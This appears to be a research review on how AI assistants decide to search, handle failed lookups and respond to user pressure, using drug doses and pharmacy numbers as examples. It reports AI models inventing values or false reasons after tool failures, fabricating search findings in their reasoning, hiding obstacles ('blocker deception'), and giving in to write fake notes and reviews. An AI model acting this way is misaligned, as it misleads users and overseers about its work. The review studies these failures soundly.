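The awareness score falls further than the search rate because a model that skips a search usually loses a point instead of gaining one. For the two selective models, the average score drops from 0.84 to under 0.6.

Part of what looked like a model recognizing the limits of its memory was therefore a reaction to wording. The questions with and without cues weren't the same questions, though, and may have differed in other ways. The instructions could also have contributed. Grok and Mistral were told to search only for current information or obscure facts they didn't know, which is close to telling them to watch for words like "current". But GPT-5 mini didn't receive that instruction because of a coding mistake, and its search rate still fell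 by 16 percentage points.

People asking for a pharmacy's phone number don't give a year and usually don't say "current". A parent asking about a paracetamol dose gives the child's weight, which also doesn't signal that the answer may have changed. On news questions without such a cue, GPT-5 mini skipped the search 18% of the time and Grok 23%. The rate could well be higher for phone numbers and doses, because the news questions at least mentioned events the models had never encountered. A question about a common drug is more like the one about the arms treaty, and both models searched only 1% of the time on questions like that. This worrying possibility is an inference, because the audit included no phone numbers or doses.

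A developer could supply the missing cue by adding today's date or the word "current" to each request. That might help with facts nobody thought to list. For a helpline number, forcing the search is about as easy to build, and it prevents the misses that remain with a cue, when these models still skipped 1–2% of searches.

### How far to trust the audit

The five models didn't receive the same prompts. One instruction never reached GPT-5 mini, and Grok's prompt contained a stray sentence about converting invoice data. Each model answered each question only once per condition, so the results don't show how much a model's decisions vary from run to run.

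The software that recorded searches was also faulty. It registered a search by Gemini 2.5 Flash on every question, whether or not one took place, so Gemini's search decisions are unknown. It registered searches by Claude 3.5 Haiku on 64% of the news questions, but Claude then abstained on most of those. In 31 of these 79 abstentions, Claude's stated reason mentioned a "future" or "fictional" date, which suggests that the search results never reached the final answer. For the other three models, the researchers checked the search records only by reading the code.

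Some questions were defective too. A few refer to "the article" without naming it, and one answer key depends on 18 November 2025 being a Sunday, but it was a Tuesday. Other questions were guessable. Without a search tool, the models correctly answered 69–79% of the news questions they attempted, compared with the 25% expected from chance.

These flaws make the exact scores unreliable, but they don't explain why Grok searched on 90% of the news questions and Mistral on 20%, since both had the instruction that discouraged searching. The finding on cues is less certain because Pathirage and Srijomkwan chose the cue words after collecting the data, and only 83 news questions lacked a cue. For GPT-5 mini and Grok, though, the 95% confidence intervals with and without a cue don't overlap. All five models are more than a year old.

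### Newer models on real requests

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) tested newer models on questions that people had really asked. The researchers collected 171,264 conversations from 613 people who donated their chat histories, then sent the same 1,000 opening messages to four models released between February and May 2026. Each model could decide whether to search.

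| | Messages that led to a search | Factuality with search | Factuality on the same messages, search off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 |

A language model assigned the factuality scores, which run up to 5. Its scores were within one point of human ratings only 67–77% of the time, so small differences such as Claude's mean little.

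The search counts don't depend on a judge, and they differ almost sixfold across the models. At most one of these models can have the right threshold for searching on these 1,000 messages. A business that switches its chatbot to another company's model may therefore change how often customers get a looked-up answer, even if its own rules stay the same.

Rewriting the search instructions helps only to a point. Amani and colleagues swapped the instructions of two OpenAI models. The older o4-mini searched on 634 messages with its own instructions and 478 with GPT-5.3-chat's. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 with its own and 169 with o4-mini's. The choice of model mattered more than the instructions in both cases.

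In the donated conversations, assistants searched more often when people asked about travel than when they asked about health. That is sensible if people mostly ask about fares and symptoms, because fares change daily. It would be a bad pattern if the health questions were about drug doses, which look like settled knowledge, because a wrong dose does far more harm than a wrong fare.

Amani and colleagues conclude that models judge well when they don't need to search, because their unsearched answers scored higher than the others. GPT-5.3-chat's unsearched answers averaged 3.97 for factuality. But those messages may have been easier. To test the conclusion, the researchers would have had to force a search on the same messages and see whether the answers improved. An average can also stay high despite a few badly wrong phone numbers if hundreds of other answers are good explanations.

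Even when an assistant searches, its answer may include facts that didn't come from the results. Amani and colleagues split the answers into single claims and found that at least 15–20% had no support in any page the search returned. In ChatGPT's answers, these unsupported claims scored 2.84 for factuality, compared with 3.47 for claims with a supporting citation right beside them. An auditor who checks only whether the assistant searched would miss an improvised number in its answer.

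Search results are often a poor substitute for the source of record. Reddit and YouTube were among the sites that ChatGPT's and Grok's searches returned most often.

### Too many referrals to French poison centres

Assistants can also err by sending people elsewhere when a plain answer would do. Noovo Info's *«Manger du moisi, c’est grave?»* (2026), an Agence France-Presse dispatch, describes the effect on France's eight poison centres, whose doctors and nurses advise the public and hospitals by phone around the clock. Besides calls about overdoses and swallowed soap, staff in Paris now get calls from people asking whether they can eat a yoghurt a day past its date, or a salad that had a slug in it.

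Jérôme Langrand, who runs the Paris centre, dates the surge to 23 July 2026, when Google began showing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its search results in France. Activity at his centre has at times more than doubled. In at least half the calls, people say they consulted Google or ChatGPT. Some apologize for calling about something that seems harmless to them, and explain that the AI's answer frightened them and included the centre's number.

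In July and August, calls rose by 22% in Toulouse, 33% in Lyon, 51% in Bordeaux and 78% in Marseille. Katharina von Fabeck, who heads the Marseille centre, puts the more recent increase there at 140%. Her centre gets 40 calls an hour between 6.30 and 10 in the evening, and only one member of staff is on duty at night. Emergency doctors also use the centre's only line when a patient in a coma urgently needs an antidote.

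The evidence that AI caused the surge is circumstantial but fairly strong. If calls double, half of them are extra, which matches the share of callers who mention Google or ChatGPT. Some of those people would have phoned anyway, and "Google" may mean an ordinary search. The large differences between cities are harder to explain, since AI Overviews weren't limited to Marseille.

Staff are reluctant to ask callers to stop ringing about trivial things because they fear missing a real poisoning, according to Antipov (2026) in *ChatGPT напугал, Google перестраховался, врачи не справляются. ИИ перегрузил токсикологические центры Франции*. Yophy (2026), in *Google et ChatGPT*, likewise warns that the centres' alarm must not deter anyone who suspects a poisoning. The centres are considering a recorded message that would ask people without symptoms to call back during office hours. This would screen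 out calls about yoghurt, but it could also delay help for a paracetamol overdose, which may cause no symptoms for hours. In October the centres' association asked the health ministry for €2 million a year to handle the extra calls.

Doctors also wrote to Google, Mistral AI and the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, asking them to improve their tools' answers, and had received no reply by late November. The companies can't simply tell their assistants to refer fewer people. On the day of the dispatch, Chauvin (2026), in *Automédication par l'intelligence artificielle*, reported that France's medicines regulator, ANSM, had warned of severe poisoning and overdose when people use AI to adjust their treatment. ANSM also cautions in the title of its own notice, *Médicaments et traitements*, that an AI's advice can be dangerous. An assistant that stopped referring people altogether would add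 to the danger of people relying on AI for treatment advice.

Unlike Fernando's private number, which Gemini gave out as a pharmacy's, the phone numbers in these referrals reached the right people, but the callers had no need to call. An assistant that looks up the poison centre's number correctly must still judge whether a slug in a salad is a reason to call.

They also expose a gap in the formula for choosing among memory, lookup and abstention, which gives abstaining a score of zero. That score is reasonable when abstaining only takes up a minute of the user's time. But when the assistant refers someone to a poison centre at nine in the evening, another caller may have to wait. Designers should therefore penalize each referral according to where it sends people, with a much smaller penalty for a web page than for a phone line with one nurse.

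A better source could also help. The French centres may expand their websites, and the Belgian ones have already changed theirs, though it is too early to know whether that reduced calls. If toxicologists published a page on common harmless exposures, an assistant could look up the expired yoghurt, answer the question, and say which symptoms would justify a call.

### What needless searches cost

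A needless search affects fewer people than a needless referral, but the user still waits, the company pays for the call, and the model has more text to work through. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) found that models used tools an average of 0.93 times on simple problems. Having tools lowered Gemini 3's average score by 11.49% compared with reasoning alone, which the researchers attribute to the extra text. The Llama models' scores fell far more, by 49.15% on simple problems.

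Giving a model a tool may make some of its answers worse. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) tests this with 500 pairs of questions in ten fields. One question in each pair needs the tool. The other comes from the same field, but a model can answer it from memory and the tool doesn't help. In the paper's illustrative example, a model answers the second kind of question correctly when it has no tool but fails when a related tool is available.

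Training can push models to overuse tools. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* reports 65% higher tool use in models that had gone through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Developers who reward models for looking up phone numbers should also check that the models haven't begun searching for facts they already know, such as Einstein's birthday.

Models seem to have better information about when they need a tool than their behaviour suggests. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built 18 test environments with easy tasks a model can do alone and harder ones that require a tool. A signal inside the models distinguished the two, but the models often called the tool even when they didn't need it. A method that reads this signal with a probe cut tool calls by 38%, while accuracy fell by 1.7%. On a more realistic search task, it removed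 up to 56% of the calls without losing accuracy.

This is encouraging for confidence-based designs, and it fits Mistral's behaviour, since in both cases the model had a useful signal but used it badly. Software that reads the signal directly may decide better than the model does by itself. But Sun and colleagues tuned their method to save calls, and the resulting 1.7% loss in accuracy, though acceptable for general questions, would be unacceptable if the lost answers included drug doses.

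None of these studies measured trust. If an assistant sends someone to a poison centre over a yoghurt, that person may well take the next referral less seriously, even when it concerns a bottle of bleach. Slow answers could have a similar effect if users get tired of waiting and switch the search off.

### Which searches to leave to the model

The studies of overuse support letting the model decide whether to search for most questions, but they are weak evidence against a short list of compulsory lookups. If 1% of requests concern lookup-only facts, forcing a search for all of them adds at most 10 searches per 1,000 requests. Without any such list, Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched on 685 more of the 1,000 messages than GPT-5.3-chat did. Even at five seconds per search, these extra searches would add less than an hour of waiting in total, spread over 685 conversations.

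Letting the model decide whether to look up the facts on the list is hard to defend. The most selective models in the audit skipped about a fifth of the searches they needed when the question gave no hint of a date, and newer models differ widely in when they search.

However, the list has to name facts rather than subjects. A rule that made the assistant give the poison centre's number whenever someone mentioned swallowing something would produce more of the calls that are exhausting staff in Marseille. The entry should require any number the assistant gives to come from the centre's own contact page. Whether a parent needs to call is a separate question, which toxicologists are better placed to answer than the people who maintain a list of phone numbers.

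## What assistants do when the lookup fails

A rule that forces a lookup guarantees only that the assistant consults a source. The source may have no entry for the pharmacy, the database may be down, or the search may return pages about other pharmacies. In each case the assistant should abstain and explain why, but the model still has to write a reply and can supply the missing fact from memory.

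*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested what a model does when a lookup fails. The researchers wrote 1,024 requests for exact values in fictional company systems, such as an account balance or a patient's latest haemoglobin result. They forced the model to call a tool that never returned a usable value. The main analysis covers the 688 requests for values that the tool was supposed to provide. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, answered 14% of these dishonestly, either by presenting a value that the tool's output couldn't support or by giving a false reason for declining.

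The rate depended mostly on whether the tool reported an error:

| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| An error message (server fault or timeout) | 0% |
| "OK", but the text stops before the value | 3.5% |
| "OK", but the result is empty | 8.1% |
| "OK", but the needed field is missing | 14.0% |
| "OK", but the information is out of date | 18.6% |
| "OK", but the value is garbled | 23.3% |
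| "OK", but the value is redacted | 45.3% |

The last figure probably exaggerates the danger. Sethi and colleagues also count repeating the unusable content as fabrication, so "your balance is [REDACTED]" counts the same as an invented balance. A customer can see that "[REDACTED]" isn't a balance, but an out-of-date value is more dangerous because it looks normal. Looking up a pharmacy that has no listing would return an empty result, and 8% is far too high if the missing fact is a drug dose.

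False reasons for declining were rare, at under 2%, but they matter too. If the bank's system times out and the assistant replies that it has no access to balances, the customer won't know to try again in a minute.

Requiring the model to write a line before its answer with the status of the lookup, either OK or FAILED, cut the dishonest share from 14.1% to 0.9%. With this instruction, 92 answers improved and one got worse. Asking the model to verify the result, without giving it a status to declare, still left 6.5%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model must have a permitted alternative to answering. They examined the standard instructions in nine software frameworks for building agents, and none specified what to do when a tool fails. Adding the status line to three of them helped, though less than in the main test. In CrewAI, the dishonest share fell from 28% to 6%.

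Software can also read the status line and block the answer. However, every lookup in this test failed, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have scored perfectly. The test doesn't measure how often the instruction would make a model reject a good result.

### A search tool that can refuse

A database can return an error when it has no record, but a search engine normally returns the closest passages it has, even if they are irrelevant. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested what models do when the search tool returns a refusal instead. They used 257 questions from Natural Questions and 300 from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article.

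Each model received every question twice, once with the full collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages and once after software had removed the relevant articles and any other passage containing the answer. A check of all 266,969 passages that the models received in the second version found none with the answer, so a correct reply could only come from memory.

The researchers compared an ordinary search with two remedies. One was a sentence in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, requiring it to answer "unknown" if the results contained no supporting evidence. The other was an explained refusal, in which the tool returned no passages and a message that it had found no reliable results and the index might lack the information. The table shows how often each model abstained when the answer was missing, averaged over the two question sets:

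| Model | Ordinary search | Search with system instruction | Explained refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 19% | 94% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 42% | >99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 36% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 14% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 21% | 4% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | Not tested | 1% |

For the first three models, the explained refusal raised average abstention from 24% to 84% and cut wrong answers from 65% to 11%. Within that average, Haiku's abstention rose from 41% to 80% on HotpotQA but only from 16% to 34% on Natural Questions.

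The refusal raised the average abstention rate of Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 from only 1.4% to 3.2%, compared with 17.3% under the system instruction. A developer who tested the refusing tool on a Qwen model and then switched to Opus would lose nearly all the protection.

### Right from memory, but not good enough

After a refusal, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered 39% of the questions correctly from memory and about 43% incorrectly. Most of the remaining attempts ended without a usable answer. When the two models did answer, they were right nearly half the time. Their true accuracy is probably somewhat higher, because the scoring software marked some correct answers wrong when the wording was unexpected.

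For trivia, answering from memory is reasonable. The basic instructions told the models to answer "unknown" if they couldn't answer, and a model that remembers who wrote a novel can answer without a passage. A user who asks about the novel would probably prefer a likely answer to none, and an error does little harm.

A lookup-only fact is different because the user can't tell which half of the answers is right. If a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, the two models would average about zero, the same as always abstaining. With a penalty of 99 points, suitable for a dangerous error, they would average about −43 points per question. Answering from memory would also require much better recall than the models showed here, and phone numbers are harder to remember than the facts tested. Those answers all came from Wikipedia, and Chandradevan and colleagues had excluded questions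 with purely numerical answers.

The system instruction tested obedience more clearly because it told the models to answer "unknown" when they had no evidence. Opus still answered most of the questions, and the answers it gave up were mostly correct. Averaged over the two sets, its correct answers fell from 41% to 26%, but its wrong answers fell only from 51% to 47%. The tool was still returning irrelevant passages, and Opus may have mistaken some of them for evidence. Across all the models, 65% of wrong answers after an ordinary search contained words copied from an irrelevant passage.

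Combining the instruction with the refusal would remove those passages and also forbid answers from memory. With both, the Qwen models abstained at least 95% of the time. Chandradevan and colleagues didn't try the combination on the Claude models, where it would be most useful.

### Findings that no search returned

Search-R1 is a 7-billion-parameter model trained to use a search tool, with a reward for exactly matching the right answer and none for "unknown". As the research on reward design would predict, it abstained on fewer than 1% of the questions. Refusals raised its average number of searches per question on Natural Questions from 2.9 to 4.6, but it answered anyway.

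In 72% of the attempts that ended in a wrong answer after a refusal, the model's written reasoning included a supposed finding that no search had returned. In one case, the model wrote "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius" after four refusals in a row and no other results. That is true of the characters in *Hamlet*, but the model hadn't found it through a search.

An invented finding is worse than an ordinary guess because it gives the reader a reason to trust the answer. If an assistant invents a finding to support a drug dose, someone who inspects its reasoning would conclude that it had looked the dose up. A reviewer therefore can't rely on the model's account of its search.

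### How to word a refusal

Chandradevan and colleagues tried five kinds of message, all without telling the models beforehand that the tool might refuse. The middle column averages both question sets for the two Qwen models and Haiku:

| What the tool returned when the answer was missing | Average abstention | Haiku on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary passages | 24% | 16% |
| Ordinary passages after a low-confidence warning | 29% | 18% |
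| An empty list | 79% | 25% |
| A code meaning "no result" | 80% | 25% |
| The code with an explanation | 84% | 34% |
| The explanation with advice to search again or answer "unknown" | 93% | 70% |

The warning had almost no effect while the irrelevant passages stayed in view. Developers should therefore withhold doubtful results rather than label them. The explicit advice affected Haiku most. Compared with the explanation alone, it doubled Haiku's abstention rate on Natural Questions and raised it from 80% to 92% on HotpotQA. It had much less effect on Opus, which still abstained on only 5% of Natural Questions and 7% of HotpotQA.

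### Catching misses without refusing good questions

In these tests the researchers knew which questions had no answer in the collection, so they could trigger every refusal correctly. A real search tool would need a detector to judge whether its results were good enough. Chandradevan and colleagues tried four with Qwen3-8B. In each cell, the first figure is for Natural Questions and the second for HotpotQA:

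| Detector | Unanswerable questions with a refusal | Answerable questions with a refusal | Abstention on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the search engine's scores | 16% / 37% | 5% / 7% | 26% / 26% |
| Relevance model, cautious setting | 26% / 39% | 4% / 6% | 29% / 32% |
| Relevance model, looser setting | 46% / 61% | 8% / 11% | 45% / 45% |
| Language model judges each passage | 61% / 71% | 28% / 34% | 54% / 57% |

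The cautious detectors missed most of the unanswerable questions. The language model caught about two thirds, but also refused at least once on roughly three in ten questions answerable from the collection.

Suppose 1,000 people ask for a phone number and the collection lacks 50 of the numbers. At the average rates in the table, the looser relevance model would refuse requests for 27 of the missing numbers and about 93 of the available ones. The language model would refuse 33 and about 300, which is six more correct refusals and roughly 200 more mistaken ones.

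An assistant can sometimes recover from a false refusal by searching again. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on answerable questions hardly changed, but it had few right answers to lose because it answered only about 30% of those questions correctly before. Haiku had more right answers to lose, and its accuracy on answerable HotpotQA questions fell from 54% to 45% with the language model as detector. It met at least one false refusal on 52% of those questions.

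Designers can avoid much of this guesswork for facts on a fixed list. A database of pharmacies either has a record for a branch or doesn't, so the software can return a definite error instead of judging whether a passage looks relevant. The model may still misspell the branch's name and miss an existing record, but the software can then ask the user to choose from similar names.

### When the tool returns a wrong value

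An assistant that obeys every refusal from a tool can still pass on a wrong number that looks like a successful result. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered what tools returned to 14 models. They tested web search with 418 factual questions, summaries by a second AI model with 45 documents, and a program that runs code with 300 calculations.

In the search test, the agents searched the live web themselves, and the researchers replaced the correct answer in the results with a false one. For a question about Germany's chancellor, the false answer might be Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. The agents adopted plausible errors like this in 68% of searches, compared with 40% of summaries and 36% of calculations. When the false answer was unrelated to the question, such as "11" for the chancellor, they still adopted it in 13% of searches.

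A model is sometimes right to adopt a search result that contradicts its memory. For example, a model trained before an election should rely on a current page for who won it. Yang and colleagues therefore also looked at questions that each model had answered correctly without a tool. The models still replaced the right answer with a plausible search error 56% of the time. Without a tool, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, when given the altered results.

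Calculations show this more clearly because the right answer can't change. Four OpenAI models solved 85–94% of the problems on their own, but adopted a wrong result on 49–60% of the problems they could solve. In a smaller search test, stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) each adopted about half of the plausible errors.

Some models noticed the problem but rarely told the user. They questioned the result in their reasoning, and in some cases stated the right value, but gave the wrong one in the final answer. When instructed to verify results, models accepted wrong ones less often from all three tools and lost little accuracy when the results were correct. Labelling a search source as unreliable also helped every model tested, but only partly.

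These findings seem to conflict with the rule for lookup-only facts, which tells the model to trust the source over its memory. They are compatible if a disagreement triggers a check but never lets the model substitute its own value. If the database gives ten times the dose that the model remembers, the software can hold the answer until it has consulted the regulator's label again or a pharmacist has reviewed the answer. Clinic phone numbers would often trigger the same check simply because the clinic had moved, so designers would have to decide which facts justify the delay.

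### Compulsory and optional checks

A small experiment suggests that such a check shouldn't depend on the model to trigger it. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 31 maths problems and tools for solving them. For each problem, hidden software replaced one tool result with a plausible wrong one.

In the compulsory version, the model had to review its reasoning and tool use before submitting a final answer. In the two optional versions, it could ask a fresh copy of the model to review a result, or use a tool that checked the result by a different method. The table counts correct answers on problems where the wrong result reached the model:

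| | No check | Compulsory review | Optional reviewer | Optional second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 21 of 29 (72%) | 28 of 28 (100%) | 23 of 29 (79%) | 23 of 29 (79%) |
| Sonnet 5 | 22 of 27 (81%) | 27 of 27 (100%) | 20 of 25 (80%) | 22 of 26 (85%) |

When the models used the optional checks, they got 25 of 26 answers right. But they called the reviewer on only 7 of 54 problems and the second method on 19 of 55, much as the Vancouver dispatchers left their protocol cards unused. This result may overstate how well the checks work, since the models may use them mainly when an error is already obvious.

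The perfect score for the compulsory review is also less impressive than it looks. Each error occurred only once, so a model that repeated the calculation got the correct result, as happened on 11 of the 55 problems in the compulsory version. The problems were also easy enough for the models to solve without tools. In one, the tool gave 88/5 as the value of 2x² − 2 at x = 3, and Sonnet worked out for itself that the answer was 16, which no model could do for a pharmacy's phone number.

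A compulsory check of a phone number has to include another lookup. Repeating the same search can correct a temporary fault, but it won't correct a false number that scammers have planted on a web page. The second lookup should therefore go to the source of record if the first one didn't.

The compulsory review also led each model to wrongly challenge a correct tool result on one of the 31 problems without errors, though neither model lost accuracy. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi didn't test a compulsory version of the two optional checks, so their results are better evidence about the effect of making a check compulsory than about which check is best.

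### Obstacles that the model doesn't report

Users can't respond sensibly to a failed lookup unless they know it failed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that, in two tests, the two new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays that the models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, so the problem was fairly specific.

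OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions in Codex, its coding agent, by adding instructions. This is consistent with the success of the status line in the tests by Sethi and colleagues. However, a pharmacy that builds a chatbot on these models would have to add similar instructions itself.

The pharmacy's software could also handle a failed lookup without relying on the model. The software receives the lookup result before the model does, so it can display "No verified number found" with a link to the contact page and remove any phone number the model writes anyway.

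## Whether the rule holds when a user pushes

A customer who reads "No verified number found" may ask again, claim to be a nurse, say that the pharmacy closes in ten minutes, or tell the assistant to stop making excuses and give its best guess. Ambulance dispatchers have a rule to repeat their request firmly when a caller is hysterical. A language model can rely only on its training and instructions, unless other software controls what it can send.

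*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to go along with a user's view even when the view is wrong. Most tests of it check whether a model abandons a correct answer. The pharmacy customer, however, is asking the assistant to produce a number, and has none of her own to defend. The tests still help show which kinds of pressure work, and on which kinds of question.

### Sixty models in nine awkward conversations

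Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, put 60 models from 13 companies through nine scripted conversations, twice each. Each script has four user messages, which Parikh sent regardless of the model's replies.

In two scripts, the user insists on a false claim. A maths teacher says that 5 × 9 is 54 and becomes contemptuous, and a parent says that water boils at 100 degrees everywhere. In four more, the user wants a document that the model shouldn't write: a doctor's note for a sick day the user never took, a reference letter signed in a former manager's name, five fake customer reviews, or a methods paragraph that leaves out three of eight study sites. In the last three, the user asks the model to approve a bad plan, such as leaving nursing school in the final semester to run an Etsy shop.

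Before running any model, Parikh wrote down the position it should keep in each script. A model *held* if it kept that position throughout and *folded* if it gave the position up in even one reply, including by taking back a warning. This strict rule suits facts that must be looked up, since one reply with a wrong number is enough to do harm. Six language models labelled every transcript, and on 198 of them their labels closely matched Parikh's own (agreement of 0.84 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level).

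Newer and more capable models folded less often. The correlation between a model's fold rate and its score on a public capability index from the research group Epoch AI was −0.64 for the first three scripts and −0.69 for six that Parikh added later to check the result. Capability and release date are too closely correlated for Parikh to tell which one matters.

Models still folded in 22% of the first set of conversations and 34% of the second. The second figure overstates how often models fold, because Parikh kept only scripts on which a trial group of 11 models had disagreed. The nursing school script also raised that figure substantially, since models folded in 83% of its conversations. If all six scripts had equal numbers of conversations, the other five averaged about 24%.

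Giving in on the nursing school script is weak evidence that a model would invent a phone number. GPT-6 Sol warned the student twice, then said it was happy for her and apologized for dwelling on the risks. It said nothing false, and Parikh accepts that a reasonable person might do the same. All nine OpenAI models released in 2026 gave in on this script both times, but seven of them didn't give in anywhere else in the second set.

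The scripts also differed in when models gave in. On the plans, most did so in the third reply or later, so the pressure probably mattered. On the documents, many models gave in immediately. Of the models that gave in, 94% on the sick note and 79% on the fake reviews did so in the first reply, compared with 43% on the multiplication script. A request for a phone number resembles a request for a document, because the user wants the model to produce something. If the resemblance holds, a designer should worry about the first reply at least as much as the fourth.

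### Repetition, authority and distress

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, separated the kinds of pressure more carefully. They asked eight models 200 questions, then pushed a particular answer three times. In the simplest version, the user only repeated the answer. In eight others, the user first added a fallacy, such as an appeal to authority or popularity, and in four the user expressed feelings such as joy, despair or anxiety. The sentences pushing the answer were the same in every version.

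Plain repetition worked best. By the last reply, models had adopted the pushed answer in 15.0% of those conversations, compared with 12.9% for fallacies and 13.2% for emotional appeals. The differences are small next to those between kinds of question:

| What the question was about | Models that adopted the user's answer |
|---|---|
| Common and clinical facts | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzles where one clue refutes the answer | 6.4% |
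| Logic puzzles where refuting it takes several clues | 29.7% |
| Exact values that nobody can know | 8.0% |
| Contested policies | 13.1% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% |

Of the 2,453 conversations that ended with the model adopting the answer, 84.0% took one push, 9.3% took two, and 6.6% took all three. For personal choices, the one-push share was at least 92% for every model, so it must have been somewhat below 84% for the other questions. A test that pushes once would therefore catch most of the failures.

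Claimed expertise seems to matter more than a bad argument does. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.2 million trials with five open models and 500 medical questions. After the model answered correctly, a user challenged it with a false claim. A physician had checked that these claims were plausible but false. The models gave in 9.0% of the time when the user claimed to be a physician and 5.1% when the user was a layperson. After adjustment for differences between questions and models, claiming to be a physician multiplied the odds of giving in by 2.6. Yang and colleagues averaged appeals to authority with seven other fallacies, which may have hidden a similar effect.

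Invented evidence, by contrast, made models less likely to give in to these follow-up challenges. They gave in 8.7% of the time when the user cited nothing, 6.6% when the user cited one fake article and 5.7% when the user cited fake guidelines. When the false claim and fake evidence came in the first message, the evidence made models slightly more likely to give in. Designers can't do much with a user's claim to be a doctor, since the assistant usually can't check it. They don't need to for a value on a drug's label, because the label is the same whoever asks.

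Patients' insistence was far more effective in *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026). Its 600 scripted patients first ask a question that contains an unsafe belief, then cite personal experience, friends and family, and online articles, and finally demand agreement. Across 20 mostly open models, the share of replies that supported the belief rose from 5.9% at the start to 58.5% after the first push and 75.7% after the last. About 87% of conversations contained at least one supportive reply, and in roughly three fifths of those, supportive replies began right after the first push.

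These rates are much higher than the ones Ping and colleagues found, partly because Joy and Farhan counted any reply that supported the belief, even one with warnings. Many of the patients also wanted approval for something they planned to do, such as delaying care, and these requests are similar to the personal choices that models endorsed 77% of the time. The pushes always came in the same order, so we can't tell from the results whether online articles are more persuasive than friends or the fourth message works better than the third because it comes later.

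The effect of urgency is harder to isolate. In Parikh's sick note script, the user's job is at stake by the third message, but almost all the models that gave in had already written the note by then. A user's distress can make a model more careful. When a user's mood turned from joy to despair, Claude Sonnet 5's endorsement of personal choices fell from 85% to 30% between the second and third replies. That drop is reassuring for someone about to make a rash decision, but it doesn't show how the model would respond to a distressed person who demands a helpline number.

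Small changes in wording also affect whether a model abandons a correct answer. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) wrote 12 ways of contradicting a correct answer and compared them with a standard one on three small models. On average, the new wordings made the models 13 to 29 percentage points less likely to accept the false answer. For one Qwen model, individual wordings ranged from 22 points less effective than the standard to 8 points more effective. A developer who tests only one wording may therefore badly misjudge how often a model accepts a false answer.

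Dutta and colleagues also found much weaker resistance than Yang and colleagues. They tested each model on facts it had answered correctly in two wordings, then applied pressure for up to four turns. The 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 accepted the false answer in 90% of cases, the 4-billion version in 83% and the 9-billion version in 55%. A company that runs a small model on its own computers shouldn't expect a rate as low as the 1.3% that much larger models achieved on common facts.

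### What an earlier answer does to a later one

In a long conversation, the model also reads its own previous replies. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, recorded wrong answers that four open models had given without evidence, then put each answer into a new conversation. It appeared either as a confident earlier reply from the assistant or as a claim by a user who was certain of it and asked for confirmation. In this part of the study, the models couldn't search but received passages that either contained the right answer or, like the results of a failed search, were only on the same topic.

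When the passages lacked the answer, a confident earlier reply made Gemma abstain 32 percentage points less often and gpt-oss 7 points less often. Gemma had abstained in 383 cases without an earlier reply, and with one it repeated the wrong answer in 160 of them. The insisting user instead raised abstention by 41 points for gpt-oss and 21 points for Qwen3.5. Gemma's abstention rate barely changed, and Nemotron hardly ever abstained.

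The rise in abstentions when users insist doesn't show that insistence makes models more honest. The insisting user asks the model to confirm a claim, and a reply that it can't confirm the claim counts as an abstention. Pagadala and colleagues therefore caution that the rise may come from the request to confirm rather than from the pressure. They changed the speaker and the wording together, so their design can't separate the effects of the two.

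User insistence on a wrong claim lowered accuracy even when the passages contained the right answer. Nemotron's accuracy was 73% without the wrong claim, 57% after its own confident reply and 40% when the user insisted. The accuracy of gpt-oss fell from 95% to 82% when the user insisted, but it abstained more often than it agreed with the user. For a fact that must be looked up, abstaining when the answer is available is a safer error than agreeing with a wrong claim.

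These results suggest that an improvised number is dangerous even if the user ignores it, because the model may repeat it later in the conversation. Software that removes an unsupported number from a reply should also remove it from the model's conversation history. Dutta and colleagues tested a related remedy on 46 conversations in which a small Llama model had accepted a false answer. When asked again with the full conversation in view, the model answered 16 correctly. When the researchers replaced the conversation with just the original question and a neutral acknowledgement, it answered 42 correctly. They found no reliable difference when they ran the same test on Qwen and DeepSeek models.

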